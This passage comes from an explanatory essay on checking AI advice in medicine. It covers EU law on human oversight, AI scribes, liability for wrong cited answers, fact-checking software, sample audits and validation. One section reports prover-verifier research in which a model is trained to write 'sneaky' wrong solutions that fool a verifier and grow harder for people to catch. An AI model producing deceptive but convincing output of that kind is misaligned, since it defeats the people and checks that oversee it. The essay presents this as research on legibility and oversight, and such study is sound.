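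The AI Act classifies medical devices that rely on AI as "high-risk" if they need assessment by an outside body. For these devices, Article 13 requires information about the system's purpose, performance and limitations, and Article 14 requires human oversight. According to Khan and Saeed's summary, clinicians must be able to understand, question, override or suspend AI-supported decisions. Human review does not free the developer from the Act's other duties, which include risk management, logging and monitoring after sale.

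These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used in employment and education
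- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which, as the National Law Review notes, include medical devices

The amendment also lets the European Commission limit specific requirements for these products where existing safety law gives equivalent protection, so the duties that take effect in 2028 may be narrower than those in the original Act.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of certain decisions. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, treats this right as a legal basis for patients to ask about AI-driven medical advice. But it covers only systems listed in Annex III, and most medical AI is classed as high-risk under the separate rules for regulated products. Annex III includes systems that rank emergency calls, but probably not dosing systems.

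Patients might instead turn to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives them a right to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions. But Ankolekar points out that a decision is no longer solely automated if a doctor makes the final call. The human review that should protect patients can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation, even if the doctor simply approved the system's recommendation.

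Ankolekar's main criticism is that neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice. A radiologist may know that a system gave a lung nodule an 87% chance of being cancer, and which part of the scan it focused on, but be unable to tell the patient why. Ankolekar suggests that an explanation should cover the recommendation, the system's confidence in practical terms, its known limitations and the alternatives, and that developers should test whether patients understand it. Such an explanation would help a patient decide, but it would not have to include what actually caused the system's advice.

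### AI-written notes as drafts

Official guidance on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, relies on the clinician even more explicitly. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official English-language documents, 13 of them specifically about scribes or AI-written records. In those 13, the main safeguard against errors is a clinician checking the note.

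Some instructions are stricter than others. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health tells clinicians to confirm that a note is "true, accurate, and complete". Ontario's privacy commissioner goes further and wants software to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure until someone has checked it. Australia's safety commission warns that AI scribes can invent a diagnosis or leave out treatment steps, and a Welsh health board that they can change "does" to "does not".

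Atiku calls this arrangement a "drafting fiction". Regulators treat the text as a harmless draft until a clinician approves it, but few specify how to check it, how long that should take or who provides the time. Approval can then do more to make the clinician answerable for errors than to remove them. In one English test of several products, all made errors in their summaries, and their accuracy changed as suppliers updated the software. A clinician who has learned which errors one version tends to make may therefore look for the wrong ones in the next.

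Atiku recommends that regulators define a reasonable standard of verification and that health services protect time for it. The analysis covers only what officials wrote, so it cannot show that verification fails in practice. Atiku also coded all the documents alone. Ontario's blocking rule does have a practical effect, because it stops unreviewed text from spreading, although software can only confirm that someone clicked "approve".

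### Who is liable for a cited but wrong answer

Liability is less settled than the duty to check. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* describes malpractice liability in the United States as falling mainly on the doctor. A patient who sues the developer instead may face the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer must warn the doctor, not the patient directly. The doctrine assumes that the doctor can evaluate the product's risks, but the article argues that this assumption fails for fluent, fabricated evidence, which the developer is better placed to detect.

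Courts are still changing the learned intermediary doctrine. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), the California Supreme Court kept the doctrine but gave patients another way to prove that a missing warning caused their injury. They can show that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. The case concerned a medical device without AI, and it is unclear how courts would apply the ruling to a chatbot's answer.

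The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly applies strict liability to software, including AI, so a patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. In many US states, it is still unclear how product liability law applies to software. A hospital that writes its own prompts or adds its own documents may take on some of the liability. Complying with the AI Act does not resolve these liability questions. In 2025, the European Commission listed a separate proposal on AI liability for withdrawal.

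The article proposes that developers share liability when the output was wrong in a way that could cause serious harm, fabricated evidence made it look credible, and the clinician could not realistically have verified it. In the article's apixaban example, the AI recommends 5 mg for an 82-year-old who meets all three criteria for the lower dose, and it invents guideline text to justify this.

The system in the constructed case would probably not meet these conditions. Its quotation is genuine, and the dose is quick to check if the rule and the patient's figures are on one screen. The disclosures that help a developer keep the FDA exemption may also help the developer in court, because they show that the doctor had the means to check. The doctor would probably remain liable, although a doctor has less reason to suspect a genuine quotation than an invented one.

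## Making checks cheaper, or checking the system instead

The law often leaves doctors responsible for checks they don't have time to do. Developers can make each check quicker, and hospitals can move some of the work to software or to experts who test the system as a whole.

### Evidence beside the claim

A verbatim quote next to a claim saves the reader from opening the source and finding the passage. The reader still has to judge whether the quote supports the claim and whether the claim fits the patient. Zhang found that the quote often doesn't fully support the claim.

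Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested how much this helps. They asked 162 members of the public to check answers, such as where a study took place, that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were plausible but wrong. One group had the whole article, another had only the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, and a third had an explanation from a language model that the researchers had prompted to justify the answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

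| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they did in error detection. People with the explanation accepted nearly every answer, which works well when most answers are right. People with the three paragraphs caught at least as many errors as those with the whole article and took about a quarter less time, but they rejected more right answers. Irons and colleagues link this to older research on automation, which found that tools that gather information usually help, but that people become worse at noticing errors when the tool also recommends a decision.

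Professionals might check more carefully than the participants, who had no stake in the answers. The benefit of short passages also seemed to shrink for answers that drew on several parts of an article. The correct dose of apixaban, for example, can depend on both the dosing rule and a separate section about interacting drugs such as ketoconazole. Software that searches for text resembling "2.5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation" could easily find the rule and miss the interaction.

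Finding evidence faster may not shorten the review either. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases, with charts of the data next to the text. The layout helped them locate information, but the reviews took as long as before because the physicians were still responsible for verifying everything.

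### One fact at a time

Atomic fact-checking splits an answer into the smallest statements that can be checked separately and links each one to a source. This helps clinicians find both the claim and the relevant passage faster. In the apixaban output, it would separate the accurate account of the label's rule from the statement "this patient should take 2.5 mg", so that the quotation no longer makes the dose seem more credible.

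Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, tested the format in a randomised trial of cancer treatment advice. The 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings. The share who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5% with atomic fact-checking, a larger effect than more traditional kinds of transparency had. But the abstract reports only trust, not how often clinicians noticed wrong recommendations, so the format may have raised trust in good and bad advice equally.

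That possibility is realistic. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, when the physician was initially wrong and the system was right, the physician adopted the system's answer 76.9% of the time if it came with a citation that seemed supportive and 34.0% of the time if it didn't. Such citations also made physicians more likely to abandon right answers for wrong ones.

In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) measured how well software checks medical answers. Their system split each answer into individual facts, with a median of seven per answer. For each fact, GPT-4o read seven newly retrieved guideline passages, judged the fact true or false, and rewrote it if false. It then revised the whole answer.

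Across four sets of questions, the software flagged between 46% and 78% of the false facts and rarely flagged true ones. The 80% hallucination detection rate in the abstract comes from a different model, MedGemma, on one set. GPT-4o detected at most half of the hallucinations in any set, although each set had only a handful. On 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment, the process improved half of the answers and made 7.5% worse.

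The software's links were also imperfect, with the right passage ranked first for 75% of facts and among the top three for 91.9%. The process used about ten times as much text processing as writing the first answer.

Splitting an answer can also create errors. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary that listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out. The software turned part of it into the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes, which that test cannot show. Splitting also cannot reveal a fact that the answer left out, such as the patient's use of ketoconazole.

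### Reasoning that weaker readers can follow

Developers can also train a model to write reasoning that is easier to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. Their goal was for a weaker model, the verifier, to accept right solutions (completeness) and reject wrong ones, even from a model trying to fool it (soundness). Each round of training has two steps:

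1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from a starting model and from earlier rounds.
2. A larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it tries to write right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it tries to write convincing wrong ones.

Let *V* be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in that role. In the version that worked best, the prover's reward was:

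- *V*, if *V* is above 0 and the solution fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
- −*V*, if *V* is above 0 and the solution does not fit the role
- −1, if *V* is 0 or below

The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only for correct answers made it more accurate, but its solutions became hard to follow, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. After several rounds of the game, the prover solved many more problems than the starting model, and people judged its helpful solutions about as well as the starting model's. It still solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

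The game also trains a model to deceive skillfully. People found this model's sneaky solutions harder to catch in later rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid losing accuracy by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. Accuracy did not fall, but the paper leaves a full test with human readers to future work.

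Neither method is meant to reveal what caused an answer. Kirchner and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings it matters more whether a solution is correct than how the model reached it. The larger obstacle in medicine is that clinical arguments depend on facts outside the text, whereas a reader can check a mathematical solution using only the problem and the text. A clear argument for a 5 mg dose could still be wrong because of a drug it leaves out.

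### Deciding before seeing the advice

A clinician who commits to an answer before seeing the system's advice can save careful checking for cases where the two disagree. The clinician has to do the extra work of solving the problem, and no step of the check gets shorter. Suppose a clinician is wrong in 10% of cases and the system in 5%, and their errors are independent. Exactly one of them is wrong in 14% of cases, and both are wrong in only 0.5%. If the clinician investigates every disagreement, few errors will get through.

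The calculation fails if the same thing misleads both the doctor and the system. In the apixaban case, the hospital doctor reads the family doctor's remark before deciding, and may write down 2.5 mg for the same reason the system recommends it.

The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered before seeing the system's advice, but they gave up about a third of the right answers that the system contradicted. In 171 other cases, they were wrong and the system was right, and they adopted its answer in 110. They didn't adopt it in the other 61, perhaps partly because they had become attached to their first answers. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell from it whether answering first helped or hurt.

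Xu and colleagues varied whether the clinician or the AI answered first in their dermatology study and found similar accuracy either way. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) compared "Human First" and "AI First" groups among 16 clinicians and found no significant difference in their trust. The case for having clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's is therefore mostly theoretical. It is weakest for questions outside a clinician's own field, where a first answer may be little more than a guess.

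### Software that decides what people check

A second model can check every claim and send only the doubtful ones to a person. VeriFact checks text about a patient, such as a hospital summary. It splits the text into statements and retrieves up to 50 related facts from the patient's record for each one. A language model then labels each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record.

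To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians judging each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or almost two and a half minutes per judgement. On sentences from AI-written summaries, the best version of VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict 92.7% of the time. Clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time, and Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better at this task than the average clinician.

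That comparison overstates VeriFact's performance. The 88.5% is for short single claims, on which VeriFact scored 88.8%. A combined verdict also reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than one person's verdict. Most statements in the AI-written summaries were supported, so a checker could score well overall while missing many of the unsupported ones.

VeriFact also treats the record as true, including old errors that staff have copied from note to note, and it can't detect omissions. In this experiment, the same Llama model wrote the summaries and judged them, so it may have repeated its own misreadings.

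Other tests show more directly that software can catch errors people miss. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) describes a study with errors planted in simulated discharge summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 97.8% of them, while cancer specialists detected 47.8% on average. But planted errors may be easier for software to find than natural ones. The software that Vladika and colleagues tested flagged only 46% of the false facts in its answers about real tumour-board cases.

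The table shows what such rates would mean for 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrong, if each human check takes two minutes and the person always judges correctly. The first checker is hypothetical, and the second has the tumour-board rates.

| How claims reach the person | Claims checked by the person | Errors found | Errors left | Minutes per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person checks everything | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
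| Software flags 80% of wrong claims and 5% of right ones | 65 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Software flags 46% of wrong claims and 1% of right ones | 19 | 9 | 11 | 4 |

The approach in the last row needs the least human work per error found but leaves more than half of the errors in place. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch than before, because a reader may assume that someone has verified any claim without a flag.

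### Declining to answer

A system can also make a check unnecessary by declining to answer when it lacks good evidence. Chanda and colleagues built a system that judges whether it has retrieved enough evidence and searches again if not. Within three rounds of searching, it found enough for 45.5% of 4,855 exam-style dermatology questions and 43.8% of 998 questions based on recent case reports. If a hospital made it decline the rest, doctors would get no answer to more than half of such questions, probably including many about the unusual cases for which they most want help.

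Having enough evidence doesn't guarantee a right answer either. When the system used GPT-5, it got 7.0% of the exam-style questions and 19.5% of the case-report questions wrong, even though it had judged its evidence sufficient for all of them. The apixaban system wouldn't have declined to answer, because it had found the right rule but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### Auditing a random sample

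A hospital can also have experts review a random sample of answers to estimate how often the system fails. Suppose they review 300 answers and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of this result is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

At a rate of 2%, the chance would be only 0.2%, so a rate that high is hard to believe. At 0.1% it would be 74%, so the result fits a rate that low very well. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

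*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of answers reviewed. The next table assumes that experts find no serious error and spend ten minutes on each answer.

| Answers reviewed | Upper limit on the rate of serious errors | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |

A hospital can spare fifty hours, and the result applies to every clinician who uses the system. But a limit of 1% could still mean up to 100 serious errors in every 10,000 answers, and the audit doesn't identify which answers contain them.

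The calculation also assumes that the experts never miss an error. If they caught only 47.8% of errors, as the cancer specialists did with the planted ones, the upper limit would be about 2.1% instead of 1%. The sample also has to be random, because answers that users have complained about would give a misleading rate. The upper limit is higher for small groups of patients. If only five of the 300 answers concern patients on dialysis and the experts find no errors in those five, the error rate for such patients could still be as high as 45%.

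Hospitals can audit an automatic checker in the same way. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two oncologists reviewed a sample of an automatic scorer's verdicts and agreed with 93.1% of them. In *One note in three* (2026), a physician reviewed 21 of the 618 errors that an automatic process had confirmed in notes by AI scribes. The researchers mixed in nine suspected errors that the process had rejected, without marking which were which, so that the physician could not just approve everything. The sample is so small that even if the physician had confirmed all 21, up to 13% of the 618 could still be false alarms.

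### Validation instead of explanation

Some critics think that medicine should rely on testing like this and stop treating explanations as a safeguard. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and relied on evidence that it helped patients. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current methods of explaining AI cannot reassure a clinician about an individual decision, and recommended rigorous validation instead. The argument has three premises:

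1. Patients benefit from accurate advice, whether or not anyone can explain how the system produced it.
2. Researchers can measure accuracy and outcomes directly.
3. Current explanations are unreliable guides to whether a particular answer is right, and can create unjustified trust.

The experiments on explanations largely support the third premise. Written explanations often raised people's trust without helping them spot errors, and models' explanations regularly omitted factors that had influenced their answers. The second premise is weaker for a system that answers open-ended questions, because a chatbot may give thousands of different kinds of advice, whereas a drug trial tests one treatment and measures a few outcomes. Even for a single dosing question, the Korean study of apixaban had too few strokes and bleeds to settle which dose was better. A hospital would often have to compare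 answers with a drug label or guideline instead of measuring what happened to patients.

Validation results also go out of date. Aspirin doesn't change, but a developer can replace a model overnight, and a hospital can start treating different patients or adopt a new guideline. Each change could require another 50 hours of review to restore the 1% limit. Defenders of validation can reply that explanations don't solve this problem either, since a new model can write equally convincing ones while making different mistakes.

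Hospitals also cannot simply hand the validation results to clinicians. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024), physicians received information about a model's quality while they considered 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They then rated the model as more reliable, much as they might have after reading an explanation, but most could not describe the validation procedures they had just read about. This favours having a hospital committee or a regulator, with the time and statistical training, judge the validation instead.

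The most serious objection is that a doctor can't tell from a low average error rate whether the patient in front of them is an exception. A system might get 99% of apixaban doses right and make most of its mistakes with patients who take ketoconazole. Testing that group separately would help, but only if someone has thought of it and there are enough such patients. An account of the system's reasoning might not reveal the exception either. The doctor needs the patient's medication list next to the label's section on interactions, which is evidence about the dose regardless of how the system chose it.
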